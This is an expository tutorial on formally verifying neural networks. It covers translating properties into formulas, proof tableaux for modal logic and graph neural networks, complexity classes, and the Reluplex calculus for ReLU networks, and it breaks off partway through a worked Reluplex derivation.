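# Tableau proof systems for verifying neural networks and building counterexample graphs

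## Networks, properties and the search for a counterexample

Neural network verification aims to prove that a network behaves as required on every possible input, or to find an input on which it does not. A verifier takes a network, a condition A on inputs and a condition B on outputs, and checks whether every input that meets A gives an output that meets B. Testing rarely settles this because the inputs that meet A are usually infinite in number, or at least too many to run, so a verifier has to reason about all of them at once. When the answer is no, the most useful thing it can return is a counterexample, which is an input that meets A but whose output violates B.

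Proof tableaux are one way to do this reasoning. A tableau is a branching search that breaks a formula into simpler requirements until every branch contains a contradiction or one branch describes a situation in which the formula is true. Logicians developed the method, but it also works for a neural network once the network is written as a formula.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains the question's "if A then B" form by starting with Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a short program computed the factorial function. The proof was possible because mathematics already defines the factorial. Nobody has a comparable definition of recognising a cat in an image, so there is nothing to prove an image classifier equivalent to. People can still state partial requirements, for instance that altering a few pixels should not change the label, or that a collision-avoidance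 network should turn the aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left.

### Feed-forward networks and their activation functions

A feed-forward network computes a function from vectors of real numbers to vectors of real numbers, in layers. Each layer first applies an affine map, which multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights and adds fixed biases, and then applies an activation function to each resulting number separately:

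$$x^{(i)} = \alpha\big(W_i\, x^{(i-1)} + b_i\big)$$

The activation function $\alpha$ has to be non-linear because a composition of affine maps is still affine, so without it a hundred layers could compute no more than one. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. One of Albarghouthi's examples has a single input $x$ and computes $z = 2x+1$ and then $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. It is small enough that we verify it by hand below.

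Much of the logical work on graphs uses truncated ReLU instead, $\mathrm{truncReLU}(x) = \min(1, \max(0, x))$, which also cuts off everything above 1. On whole numbers it returns only 0 or 1, which one can read as false and true, and this is most of its appeal to logicians. ReLU can imitate it. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, use the identity

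$$\mathrm{truncReLU}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)\big)$$

For $x \le 0$, both inner terms are zero. Between 0 and 1, only the first is nonzero, and it equals $x$. Above 1, the difference is $x - (x-1) = 1$. Since the difference is never negative, the outer ReLU does not change it, and *The Boolean Power of ReLU* (Barceló, Lanzinger and colleagues, 2026) omits the outer ReLU. Including it makes the result the output of a ReLU unit, as a layered network requires.

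The identity assumes exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, $2^{25} - 1$ rounds to $2^{25}$, so at $x = 2^{25}$ the right-hand side is 0, while truncated ReLU gives 1. Anyone verifying a network as it runs on a machine has to account for such rounding errors.

### Graph neural networks

Schwarzentruber (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*, gives two objections to feeding an ordinary network a graph as one long vector of its adjacency matrix and vertex labels. Graphs vary in size, while a feed-forward network has a fixed number of inputs. Listing the same vertices in another order can also produce a different matrix, so the network might change its answer even though the graph is the same.

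A graph neural network (GNN) avoids both troubles by applying one rule at every vertex. Each vertex $u$ carries a vector of numbers, its features. A layer computes the new vector of $u$ from the old vector of $u$ and from an aggregate of the old vectors of its successors, which are the vertices that edges from $u$ lead to:

$$x_u^{(t)} = \alpha\Big(A_t\, x_u^{(t-1)} + B_t \sum_{v\,:\,u \to v} x_v^{(t-1)} + b_t\Big)$$

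Training determines the matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ and the bias $b_t$. The aggregation function here is the sum, but other designs use the maximum, minimum, mean or a weighted sum. After the last layer, the classifier outputs yes or no by checking whether one vertex's vector satisfies a linear inequality. Its input is therefore a pointed graph, which is a graph with one vertex singled out.

Schwarzentruber works through one layer on a graph with vertices $u$, $v$ and $w$ and edges $u \to v$, $u \to w$, $v \to w$ and $w \to u$. Each vertex holds one number, and the linear map is "$-3$ times own value plus 2 times the sum".

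| Step | $u$ | $v$ | $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Values sent by successors | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $-3$ × own value + 2 × sum | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| After ReLU | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A second layer with the simpler map "own value plus sum" turns 4, 0, 0 into 4, 0, 4. If the final test is "value at least 1", the network accepts $u$ and $w$ and rejects $v$. The 4 at $w$ came from $u$, which got it from its own successors one layer earlier. Each layer lets information travel one edge further, so after $L$ layers, whether the network accepts a vertex depends only on the part of the graph within $L$ steps of it.

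Definitions differ slightly between papers. In *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024) let a vertex sum over its predecessors as well, with a separate matrix, and allow a global readout, which sums over all vertices of the graph. They accept a vertex when the first entry of its final vector is at least 1/2, and note that another threshold would not affect their results.

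The activation function matters more. By the identity above, ReLU networks can compute everything that truncated-ReLU networks can, but the converse is false. Barceló and colleagues construct a yes-or-no test on vertices that a ReLU network can compute but that no network built from truncated-ReLU and identity layers can, even with arbitrary real weights.

### From a property to a formula

Sälzer and colleagues illustrate their method with a fictitious social network in which accounts are vertices and a GNN flags bots. They want a guarantee that the GNN flags every account sending 100 or more messages per minute. Let $x$ be the number of messages an account sends per minute and $y$ the GNN's output, with $y \ge 0.6$ meaning "bot". The guarantee is a pair of linear inequalities, $x \ge 100$ on the input and $y \ge 0.6$ on the output. In general, each side may be a system of inequalities over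 several features. The property is valid if, for every pointed graph whose singled-out vertex satisfies the input system, the GNN's output satisfies the output system.

The next step is to write the network itself as a formula $\varphi_N$, a list of equations that tie the outputs to the inputs. With $\varphi_{in}$ and $\varphi_{out}$ for the two conditions,

$$\text{the property is valid} \iff \varphi_{in} \wedge \varphi_N \wedge \neg\varphi_{out} \ \text{is unsatisfiable.}$$

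A formula is satisfiable if it has a model, which is a choice of input and values that makes it true. In any model of the formula above, the input meets $\varphi_{in}$, the equations in $\varphi_N$ ensure that the outputs are those the network computes, and these outputs violate $\varphi_{out}$, so the input is a counterexample. Conversely, running the network on any counterexample produces values that make every part of the formula true. Searching for a counterexample is therefore equivalent to searching for a model of the formula.

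When $\varphi_{out}$ consists of several inequalities, its negation is a disjunction, because a counterexample needs to violate only one of them. The formula also has to stay small. In a GNN, the expression for each second-layer feature repeats the first-layer expressions several times, so a formula written out in full could multiply in length with every layer. Sälzer and colleagues store the formula as a directed acyclic graph in which each shared part appears once, so the translation takes polynomial time.

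In the example, the relevant output is $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x/125)$. An account with 100 messages gets an output of 0.8, and higher counts give higher outputs, so the guarantee holds. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the guarantee fail for every count from 100 up to, but not including, 112.5. The same reduction covers conditions on an account's surroundings, such as "its friends send more than 1000 messages per minute in total", if the formula language has a symbol for aggregation.

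Users may also want to compare a network with a specification $\varphi$ in other ways. *Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2025) gives the example of a network that recommends people to one another, where $\varphi$ is "has a violinist friend". Here $N$ stands for "the network recommends this person".

- Does the network recommend everyone with a violinist friend? Yes, exactly when $\varphi \wedge \neg N$ is unsatisfiable.
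- Does everyone it recommends have a violinist friend? Yes, exactly when $N \wedge \neg\varphi$ is unsatisfiable.
- Can it recommend somebody with a violinist friend at all? Yes, exactly when $\varphi \wedge N$ is satisfiable, and here the model is the example one hoped to find.

To show that the network and the specification agree completely, one runs the first two checks.

### What a tableau does with the formula

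A proof tableau starts with the formula at its root. Rules replace the formula with simpler requirements that any model would have to meet. A conjunction puts both its parts on the same branch, and a disjunction splits the branch in two. A branch closes when its requirements contradict each other, which is called a clash. If a branch has no clash and no rules left to apply, it is open, and one can read a model from it.

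We can prove that the one-input network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x+1)$ has the property "if $x \ge 1$ then $y \ge 3$" by refuting the conjunction of four constraints: $x \ge 1$, $z = 2x+1$, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $y < 3$. The ReLU equation is a disjunction, so the tableau splits into two branches. In the first, $z \ge 0$ and $y = z$, so $y = 2x+1 \ge 3$, which contradicts $y < 3$. In the second, $z < 0$ and $y = 0$, but $z < 0$ contradicts $z = 2x+1 \ge 3$. Both branches close, so the property holds for every $x \ge 1$.

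If the property is $y \ge 4$ instead, the branch with $z < 0$ still closes, but the branch with $y = z$ leaves the constraints $x \ge 1$ and $2x+1 < 4$, which $x = 1$ satisfies. The network outputs 3 there, so $x = 1$ is a counterexample.

A closed tableau is also a proof in a more familiar sense, once one turns it upside down. A sequent, in the calculus that Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s, has the form $\Gamma \vdash \Delta$ and means that if all formulas in $\Gamma$ hold, at least one in $\Delta$ holds. With nothing on the right, $\Gamma \vdash$ means that the formulas in $\Gamma$ cannot all hold together. That is the situation at the end of a closed branch. For the property $y \ge 3$, the tableau read from its leaves back to its root gives this derivation:

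| Sequent | Justification |
|---|---|
| $x \ge 1,\ z = 2x+1,\ z \ge 0,\ y = z,\ y < 3 \ \vdash$ | linear arithmetic |
| $x \ge 1,\ z = 2x+1,\ z < 0,\ y = 0,\ y < 3 \ \vdash$ | linear arithmetic |
| $x \ge 1,\ z = 2x+1,\ y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z),\ y < 3 \ \vdash$ | the ReLU equation leaves only the two cases above |
| $x \ge 1,\ z = 2x+1,\ y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ \vdash\ y \ge 3$ | $y < 3$ changes sides and becomes its negation |

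A tableau that closes on a formula becomes a sequent proof of the formula's negation. Here the negation is "not (input condition and network and not output condition)", which is the property being verified and the last line of the proof. Each branch split in the tableau, read from the leaves up, becomes a proof step that joins two premises.

In the usual terminology of refutation proofs, soundness means that if every branch closes, the formula has no model, and so the property holds. Completeness means that if the formula has no model, the system can close every branch. A finished search that ends with an open branch then implies that a counterexample exists. Schwarzentruber swaps the two names in his notes because he treats the tableau as a procedure for finding models. For him, soundness means that a run without a clash implies a satisfiable formula, and completeness means that a satisfiable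 formula has such a run. Each of his theorems is the contrapositive of the guarantee that has the other name in the usual terminology. For a verifier to always give an answer, its search must also terminate.

### The other tableau

"Tableau" also refers to the table of equations used by the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Each row expresses one variable in terms of others, as in $z = 2x + 1$. The algorithm's basic step, the pivot, solves a row for a different variable, here $x = \tfrac{1}{2}z - \tfrac{1}{2}$, and substitutes the result into the other rows. Pivoting does not change the solutions of the equations. A simplex tableau never branches and contains no logical connectives.

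Proof tableaux and simplex tableaux are easy to confuse because some verifiers use both. Once a branch of a proof tableau for a ReLU network has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, only linear constraints remain, and the simplex algorithm can determine whether they have a solution. Such a verifier may have a simplex tableau at every node of its proof tableau.

### How hard the question is

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the input. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. The examples below concern the search for a counterexample, except in the coNP row. A quantized network uses only numbers from a finite set, each stored in a fixed number of bits.

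| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Every yes-answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. | Quantized GNNs with a fixed number of layers and a small bound on successors |
| coNP | Every no-answer has such a certificate. | Proving the property for those same networks |
| PSPACE | Some algorithm needs only polynomial memory, though perhaps exponential time. | Quantized GNNs with any number of layers |
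| NEXPTIME | Every yes-answer has a certificate that a computer can check in exponential time. | ReLU GNNs with unbounded numbers, on directed graphs, summing over successors only |
| Undecidable | No algorithm gives the right answer on every instance. | ReLU GNNs with unbounded numbers, on undirected graphs |

The first three examples come from Sälzer and colleagues, and the last two from Benedikt and colleagues. For the NP entry, the certificate is the counterexample, a tree of limited depth and branching that anyone can check by running the network on it.

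Schwarzentruber's slides describe PSPACE as roughly "implementable", which is optimistic, since an algorithm that fits in memory may still take too long to be practical. The class still suits tableaux well. A tableau procedure guesses which side of each disjunction to follow, and by Savitch's theorem of 1970, systematic search can replace the guessing and still need only polynomial memory. So it is enough to design a tableau that keeps one branch in memory at a time. For the undecidable cases, no tableau system can be sound, complete and guaranteed to terminate.

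## How a tableau for modal logic builds a graph

The tableau for basic modal logic, K, builds a graph as it runs and needs to keep only one path of the search in memory. K's formulas describe a vertex and whatever lies within a few edges of it, so their models are pointed graphs, which are also what a GNN classifies. The main limitation is that every feature is either true or false. Tableaux for GNNs follow the same pattern, with extra rules for numbers and aggregation.

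### Formulas about a vertex and its successors

Formulas of K combine atomic propositions such as $p$ and $q$ with "not", "and", "or" and two more operators. The diamond formula $\Diamond\varphi$ is true at a vertex if at least one successor satisfies $\varphi$, and the box formula $\Box\varphi$ is true if all successors do. If edges lead from people to their friends and $p$ means "is a violinist", then $\Diamond p$ is the specification "has a violinist friend" from the recommendation example, and $\Box p$ means that all of a person's friends are violinists. $\Box p$ is also true of somebody with no friends, so it does not imply $\Diamond p$.

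Formulas with nested operators can describe vertices more than one step away. For example, $\Diamond\Box p$ means "has a friend whose friends are all violinists". The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of diamonds and boxes nested inside one another. Whether a formula of depth $k$ is true at a vertex depends only on the part of the graph within $k$ steps of that vertex, and so does the output there of a GNN with $k$ layers.

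K cannot express how many successors satisfy $p$, since $\Diamond p$ is true whether a person has one violinist friend or fifty. K is therefore closer to a GNN that aggregates by maximum than to one that sums. If features are 0 or 1, the maximum over a vertex's successors is 1 exactly when some successor has a 1. Schwarzentruber leaves it as an exercise to prove that modal logic and GNNs with maximum aggregation have the same expressive power.

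Before the search starts, one rewrites the formula in negative normal form, where negation signs stand only in front of atomic propositions. Otherwise a formula such as $\neg(\varphi \wedge \psi)$ would hide a disjunction, and the tableau would not know to branch. The rewriting pushes negations inward:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\neg(\varphi \wedge \psi) &\ \text{becomes}\ \neg\varphi \vee \neg\psi & \qquad \neg\Diamond\varphi &\ \text{becomes}\ \Box\neg\varphi \\
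\neg(\varphi \vee \psi) &\ \text{becomes}\ \neg\varphi \wedge \neg\psi & \qquad \neg\Box\varphi &\ \text{becomes}\ \Diamond\neg\varphi
\end{aligned}
$$

Double negations cancel, and an implication $\varphi \to \psi$ becomes $\neg\varphi \vee \psi$. At worst each atom gains a negation sign, so the formula hardly grows.

### The rules

A branch of the tableau is a collection of terms of two kinds. The term $(\sigma\ \varphi)$ means that $\varphi$ must hold at the vertex named $\sigma$, and $(R\ \sigma\ \sigma')$ means there is an edge from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$. The search starts with a single term, which places the whole formula at one vertex. Schwarzentruber gives five rules.

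| Rule | The branch contains | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| And | $(\sigma\ \varphi \wedge \psi)$ | adds $(\sigma\ \varphi)$ and $(\sigma\ \psi)$ |
| Or | $(\sigma\ \varphi \vee \psi)$ | splits the branch, adding $(\sigma\ \varphi)$ on one side and $(\sigma\ \psi)$ on the other |
| Clash | $(\sigma\ p)$ and $(\sigma\ \neg p)$ | closes the branch |
| Diamond | $(\sigma\ \Diamond\varphi)$ | creates a new vertex $\sigma'$ and adds $(R\ \sigma\ \sigma')$ and $(\sigma'\ \varphi)$ |
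| Box | $(\sigma\ \Box\varphi)$ and $(R\ \sigma\ \sigma')$ | adds $(\sigma'\ \varphi)$ |

The diamond rule creates a new vertex for each diamond formula. If $\Diamond p$ and $\Diamond\neg p$ had to share a successor, the branch would close, even though a vertex with two successors can satisfy both. The box rule acts on every edge out of $\sigma$, including edges that the diamond rule adds later, but it never creates a vertex.

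The search always terminates, because the rules only add parts of formulas already on the branch, and the modal depth drops with every step along an edge. This argument depends on K placing no conditions on the graph. In the logic K4, edges are transitive, so $\Box\varphi$ requires $\varphi$ to hold at a vertex's successors and at their successors too. A tableau for K4 therefore has to pass on both $\varphi$ and $\Box\varphi$, and a formula such as $\Diamond p \wedge \Box\Diamond p$ could produce new vertices forever. *PSPACE-completeness of bimodal transitive weak-density logic* (2025) describes the standard remedy, which goes back to the computer scientist Richard Ladner. His procedure detects loops by keeping a stack of the diamond formulas it has handled and the contexts in which it handled them.

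### A false claim and the graph that refutes it

Consider the claim "if some successor has $p$ and some successor has $q$, then some successor has both", or

$$(\Diamond p \wedge \Diamond q) \to \Diamond(p \wedge q).$$

We test the formula by searching for a model of its negation, which in negative normal form is $\Diamond p \wedge \Diamond q \wedge \Box(\neg p \vee \neg q)$. Let $w$ be the starting vertex.

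| Step | Terms added | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(w\ \ \Diamond p \wedge \Diamond q \wedge \Box(\neg p \vee \neg q))$ | start |
| 2 | $(w\ \Diamond p)$, $(w\ \Diamond q)$, $(w\ \Box(\neg p \vee \neg q))$ | and, twice |
| 3 | $(R\ w\ u)$, $(u\ p)$ | diamond, for $\Diamond p$ |
| 4 | $(R\ w\ v)$, $(v\ q)$ | diamond, for $\Diamond q$ |
| 5 | $(u\ \neg p \vee \neg q)$, $(v\ \neg p \vee \neg q)$ | box, once per edge |

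The two disjunctions remain. Taking $u$ first gives three branches:

| Choice at $u$ | Choice at $v$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $\neg p$ | not needed | clash, because $u$ already has $p$ |
| $\neg q$ | $\neg q$ | clash, because $v$ already has $q$ |
| $\neg q$ | $\neg p$ | open |

The terms on the open branch describe a graph with a root $w$ and edges from $w$ to $u$ and $v$, where $u$ has only $p$ and $v$ has only $q$. The branch places no atom at $w$, so we can make both atoms false there. One successor of $w$ has $p$ and the other has $q$, but neither has both, so the claim is false at $w$. Similarly, a person can have a violinist friend and a cellist friend without having a friend who plays both instruments.

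The claim becomes true if every successor has $q$. The negation is then $\Diamond p \wedge \Box q \wedge \Box(\neg p \vee \neg q)$. Its only diamond creates one successor, which receives $p$, $q$ and $\neg p \vee \neg q$. Since $\neg p$ contradicts $p$ and $\neg q$ contradicts $q$, no counterexample exists.

With nested operators, a bad choice may produce its clash further down the graph. Schwarzentruber works through the formula

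$$\Diamond(\neg p \wedge \Diamond(p \wedge q)) \wedge \Box(\Box\neg q \vee \Diamond p).$$

Its first diamond creates a successor $u$ with $\neg p$, $\Diamond(p \wedge q)$ and the disjunction from the box. Choosing $\Box\neg q$ causes no conflict at $u$, but the successor required by $\Diamond(p \wedge q)$ would need both $q$ and $\neg q$. Choosing $\Diamond p$ leaves the branch open and gives $u$ two successors, one for $p$ and one for $p \wedge q$. The first is redundant because the second also has $p$, so a tableau's model need not be the smallest one that satisfies the formula.

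### Why open branches and models correspond

The method works because an open branch always yields a model and a satisfiable formula always has an open branch. Schwarzentruber proves both facts by induction on modal depth.

For the first fact, let $\Gamma$ be the set of formulas that an open branch places at a vertex. If $\Gamma$ has no diamonds or boxes, one vertex is enough for a model. We make an atom true exactly when it is in $\Gamma$. If $\neg p$ is in $\Gamma$, then $p$ is not, because otherwise the branch would have closed. So $p$ is false and $\neg p$ is true. A conjunction in $\Gamma$ is true because both of its parts are in $\Gamma$, and a disjunction is true because at least one part is.

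If $\Gamma$ contains diamonds, each $\Diamond\psi$ gets its own successor, which must satisfy $\psi$ and every $\chi$ for which $\Box\chi$ is in $\Gamma$. These formulas have smaller modal depth, so by the induction hypothesis they have a model that is a tree. We take one such tree per diamond and join them by adding a root with an edge to the top of each. Then each $\Diamond\psi$ holds at the new root because $\psi$ is true at the top of the tree built for it. Each $\Box\chi$ holds there because $\chi$ is true at the top of every tree and the root has no other successors. Adding the root doesn't change what is true inside the trees, since the truth of diamonds and boxes depends only on worlds reached by following edges forward, and no edge leads back to the root.

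The result is a tree whose depth is at most the modal depth of the formula and whose arity is at most the number of diamonds in it. Every satisfiable formula of K has a tree model, so none requires a graph with cycles. *On the Complexity of Elementary Modal Logics* (2008) shows this by "unrolling" a graph into a tree, with one tree vertex for each path from the starting vertex. A vertex with an edge to itself unrolls into an endless chain of copies, but a formula of depth $k$ depends only on the first $k$ steps. This tableau never returns a cyclic graph, even when the user would find one more natural.

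For the second fact, suppose the formula is true at some vertex of a graph $G$. We can find an open branch by matching each vertex name in the tableau to a vertex of $G$, so that every formula on the branch is true at the matching vertex.

- At a disjunction, we follow a side that is true in $G$.
- When the diamond rule creates a vertex for $\Diamond\varphi$, we match it to a successor in $G$ that satisfies $\varphi$, which must exist because $\Diamond\varphi$ is true.
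- The "and" and box rules need no choice, because whatever they add is already true in $G$.

Two names may match the same vertex of $G$ without affecting the argument. A clash would require $p$ and $\neg p$ to be true at one vertex of $G$, so this branch never closes.

### Keeping one path in memory

The tree can be exponentially larger than the formula, so storing all of it may be impossible. The recursive procedure that Schwarzentruber calls satK avoids this by visiting the tree depth-first. Given a set $\Gamma$ of formulas for one vertex, it does the following:

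1. Break up the conjunctions and disjunctions in $\Gamma$ until none are left, guessing a side of each disjunction.
2. Reject if $\Gamma$ contains both $p$ and $\neg p$ for some atom $p$.
3. For each $\Diamond\psi$ in $\Gamma$, call satK on the set containing $\psi$ and every $\chi$ with $\Box\chi$ in $\Gamma$.

The run accepts if nothing rejects. In the example with $u$ and $v$, the root makes one call on $\{p, \neg p \vee \neg q\}$ and another on $\{q, \neg p \vee \neg q\}$. After the first call succeeds, the procedure can discard everything about $u$ before it starts on $v$, because no formula of K relates two successors to each other. Formulas that count successors do relate them, so the counting logic needs a more complex procedure.

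Let $n$ be the length of the original formula. Each $\Gamma$ is a set of the formula's subformulas. There are at most about $n$ of these, so about $n$ bits can record $\Gamma$. The calls nest no deeper than the modal depth, which is also at most $n$. The procedure therefore needs memory at most proportional to $n^2$, although its running time may be exponential. A verifier that must also return the graph can write vertices to a file as it goes, and that file may be exponentially long.

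The procedure still guesses, so it is non-deterministic, which means it accepts an input if some sequence of guesses leads to acceptance. Savitch's theorem shows that systematic search can replace the guesses. If a non-deterministic algorithm uses $s$ bits of memory, where $s$ is at least logarithmic in the input length, a deterministic one can solve the same problem with memory proportional to $s^2$.

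The proof treats a run as a path through snapshots of the algorithm's memory. To test whether one snapshot can lead to another in at most $2^k$ steps, a recursive procedure tries every possible midpoint, testing the first half of the path and then reusing the same memory to test the second. The number of snapshots is at most exponential in $s$, so a $k$ proportional to $s$ is enough. The recursion is then about $s$ levels deep, and each level stores a few snapshots of about $s$ bits, so the total memory is on the order of $s^2$ bits. Since the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, satisfiability for K is in PSPACE.

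Savitch's theorem is convenient for satK, but a program can backtrack instead, storing which side it is trying for each disjunction at the vertices on the current path. This takes roughly another $n$ bits per vertex, and the total space stays around $n^2$, compared with about $n^4$ from applying the theorem directly. According to *PSPACE-completeness of bimodal transitive weak-density logic*, Ladner's own algorithm was deterministic and used explicit loops where later presentations use guesses.

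### Why the problem is PSPACE-hard

Ladner also showed in 1977 that one cannot expect to do much better. His paper *The computational complexity of provability in systems of modal propositional logic* reduces every problem solvable in polynomial memory (the class PSPACE) to provability in K. A formula is provable exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, and PSPACE is closed under complement, so satisfiability is PSPACE-complete too.

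The reduction starts from quantified Boolean formulas, such as $\exists p_1 \forall p_2\,(p_1 \vee p_2)$, whose variables range over true and false. Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. One can think of it as a game in which one player sets the $\exists$ variables and tries to make the part after the quantifiers true, while the opponent sets the $\forall$ variables. The formula is true if the $\exists$ player has a winning strategy.

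Modal logic can describe the tree of all possible plays. For $m$ variables, Schwarzentruber uses the formula

$$\mathrm{TREE} = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{m} \Box^{i-1}\Big[\Diamond p_i \wedge \Diamond\neg p_i \wedge \bigwedge_{j<i}\big((p_j \leftrightarrow \Box p_j) \wedge (\neg p_j \leftrightarrow \Box\neg p_j)\big)\Big].$$

The prefix $\Box^{i-1}$, a row of $i-1$ boxes, makes the formula after it apply at every vertex $i-1$ steps below the root. Each of these vertices must have a successor where $p_i$ is true and one where it is false. The remaining conjuncts copy the values of the earlier variables to all successors, so a vertex $m$ steps below the root records a complete play.

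Finally, we add a diamond for each $\exists$ and a box for each $\forall$, in order. The example above becomes $\mathrm{TREE} \wedge \Diamond\Box(p_1 \vee p_2)$. This is satisfiable because the diamond can lead to a successor where $p_1$ is true, and $p_1$ stays true at all of that vertex's successors. If we replace $p_1 \vee p_2$ by $p_1 \wedge p_2$, the quantified formula is false because the opponent can make $p_2$ false. The modal formula is likewise unsatisfiable, because TREE requires a successor where $p_2$ is false at every vertex the diamond can lead to.

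The length of TREE grows only about quadratically with $m$, but every tree model of it has at least $2^m$ leaves. This rules out the simplest way to show that satisfiability is in NP, which is to guess a tree model and check it in polynomial time. This method works if we fix the modal depth at a constant $k$. A tree of depth $k$ in which each vertex has at most $n$ successors has on the order of $n^k$ vertices, which is polynomial in $n$, so satisfiability is then in NP.

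## Reluplex: a calculus for feed-forward ReLU networks

A tableau for a feed-forward ReLU network uses numeric variables instead of K's atoms, so a branch closes when its linear constraints have no common solution. The simplest tableau splits every ReLU into an active case (output equal to the input) and an inactive case (output 0), as in the one-input example above. A network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$ combinations of cases, or about $10^{90}$.

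*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a calculus that avoids most of these splits. The name stands for "ReLU with simplex". The simplex algorithm lets variables temporarily violate their bounds and corrects them one at a time. Reluplex also lets a ReLU's output temporarily differ from the value its input determines, and it splits the ReLU only when repeated attempts to correct the mismatch fail.

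### What a configuration contains

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables. The variable $b$ is the weighted sum that enters the ReLU and $f$ is the value that leaves it, so a solution must have $f = \max(0, b)$. Each node of the search tree is either one of the verdicts SAT and UNSAT or a configuration $\langle \mathcal{B}, T, l, u, \nu, R \rangle$:

- $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of basic variables, which are the ones that the simplex tableau expresses in terms of the others.
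- $T$ is the simplex tableau. It has one row $x_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\, x_j$ for each basic variable $x_i$, with only non-basic variables on the right.
- $l$ and $u$ give each variable a lower and an upper bound, which may be infinite.
- $\nu$ is the current assignment, which gives each variable a real number.
- $R$ is the set of ReLU pairs $(b, f)$.

Reluplex encodes a linear constraint by adding an auxiliary variable equal to the constraint's linear part and turning the constant into a bound. For example, $z = 2x + 1$ becomes the row $a = z - 2x$ with $l(a) = u(a) = 1$. At the start, the auxiliary variables are basic and every variable is 0. This assignment satisfies every row but usually violates some bounds. All later assignments also satisfy every row.

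The calculus covers constraints with $=$, $\le$ and $\ge$, but the negation of an output condition is often a strict inequality. For example, the negation of $y \ge 3$ is $y < 3$. Simplex has a known extension for strict inequalities, which Katz and colleagues omit from their presentation. A solver that uses $y \le 3$ instead may return a point with $y = 3$, which does not violate the property $y \ge 3$.

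### The rules

When a basic variable is out of bounds, one can correct it only by moving a non-basic variable in its row. The set $\mathit{slack}^+(x_i)$ contains the non-basic variables that have room to move in a direction that increases $x_i$:

$$\mathit{slack}^+(x_i) = \{x_j \notin \mathcal{B} : (T_{ij} > 0 \text{ and } \nu(x_j) < u(x_j)) \text{ or } (T_{ij} < 0 \text{ and } \nu(x_j) > l(x_j))\}$$

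The set $\mathit{slack}^-(x_i)$ is defined the same way, but with the signs of $T_{ij}$ swapped, and contains the variables that can decrease $x_i$. In the table, a pair is "broken" if $\nu(f) \ne \max(0, \nu(b))$.

| Rule | Premise | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot₁ | A basic $x_i$ is below its lower bound, and $x_j \in \mathit{slack}^+(x_i)$. | Pivots the row of $x_i$, so that $x_j$ becomes basic and $x_i$ non-basic. |
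| Pivot₂ | A basic $x_i$ is above its upper bound, and $x_j \in \mathit{slack}^-(x_i)$. | Same as Pivot₁. |
| Update | A non-basic $x_j$ is out of bounds. | Adds a number $\delta$ to $x_j$ that brings it within bounds, and adds $\delta\, T_{ij}$ to each basic $x_i$. |
| Failure | A basic $x_i$ is too low and $\mathit{slack}^+(x_i)$ is empty, or too high and $\mathit{slack}^-(x_i)$ is empty. | Closes the branch with UNSAT. |
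| Update_b | A pair is broken, $b$ is non-basic and $\nu(f) \ge 0$. | Moves $b$ to the value of $f$ and adjusts the basic variables. |
| Update_f | A pair is broken and $f$ is non-basic. | Moves $f$ to $\max(0, \nu(b))$ and adjusts the basic variables. |
| PivotForRelu | A variable from a ReLU pair is basic, and $x_j$ has a nonzero coefficient in its row. | Swaps the two variables as in Pivot₁. |
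| ReluSplit | $l(b) < 0 < u(b)$ | Creates two branches, one with $u(b) := 0$ (inactive) and one with $l(b) := 0$ (active). |
| ReluSuccess | All variables are within bounds and no pair is broken. | Ends the branch with SAT. |

Ordinary simplex consists of the first four rules and a success rule that checks only the bounds. PivotForRelu is for broken pairs in which both variables are basic, because neither repair rule applies to them directly.

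As printed, ReluSplit changes only the bounds of $b$. A solver also has to impose $f = b$ on the active branch and $f = 0$ on the inactive one. Otherwise, $b = 0$ and $f = 0.5$ could satisfy every bound on the active branch and still violate $f = \max(0, b)$. Katz and colleagues state these equations when they encode ReLUs for other solvers, but not in the rule or in the completeness proof that relies on it.

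### A derivation on a network with two ReLUs

Katz and colleagues illustrate the rules on the network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, asking whether some $x$ in $[0, 1]$ gives a $y$ in $[0.5, 1]$. The network's output is $|x|$, so their description of it as always identical to the input is correct only for $x \ge 0$, which covers every input in the example.

Let $(b_1, f_1)$ be the pair for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $(b_2, f_2)$ the pair for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The initial rows are

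$$a_1 = -x + b_1, \qquad a_2 = x + b_2, \qquad a_3 = -f_1 - f_2 + y.$$

The auxiliary variables $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ have lower and upper bounds of 0, which enforces $b_1 = x$, $b_2 = -x$ and $y = f_1 + f_2$. The variables $f_1$ and $f_2$ have a lower bound of 0, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ have no bounds.

| Step | Rules | $x$ | $b_1$ | $f_1$ | $b_2$ | $f_2$ | $y$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
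| 0 | start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Update $y$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
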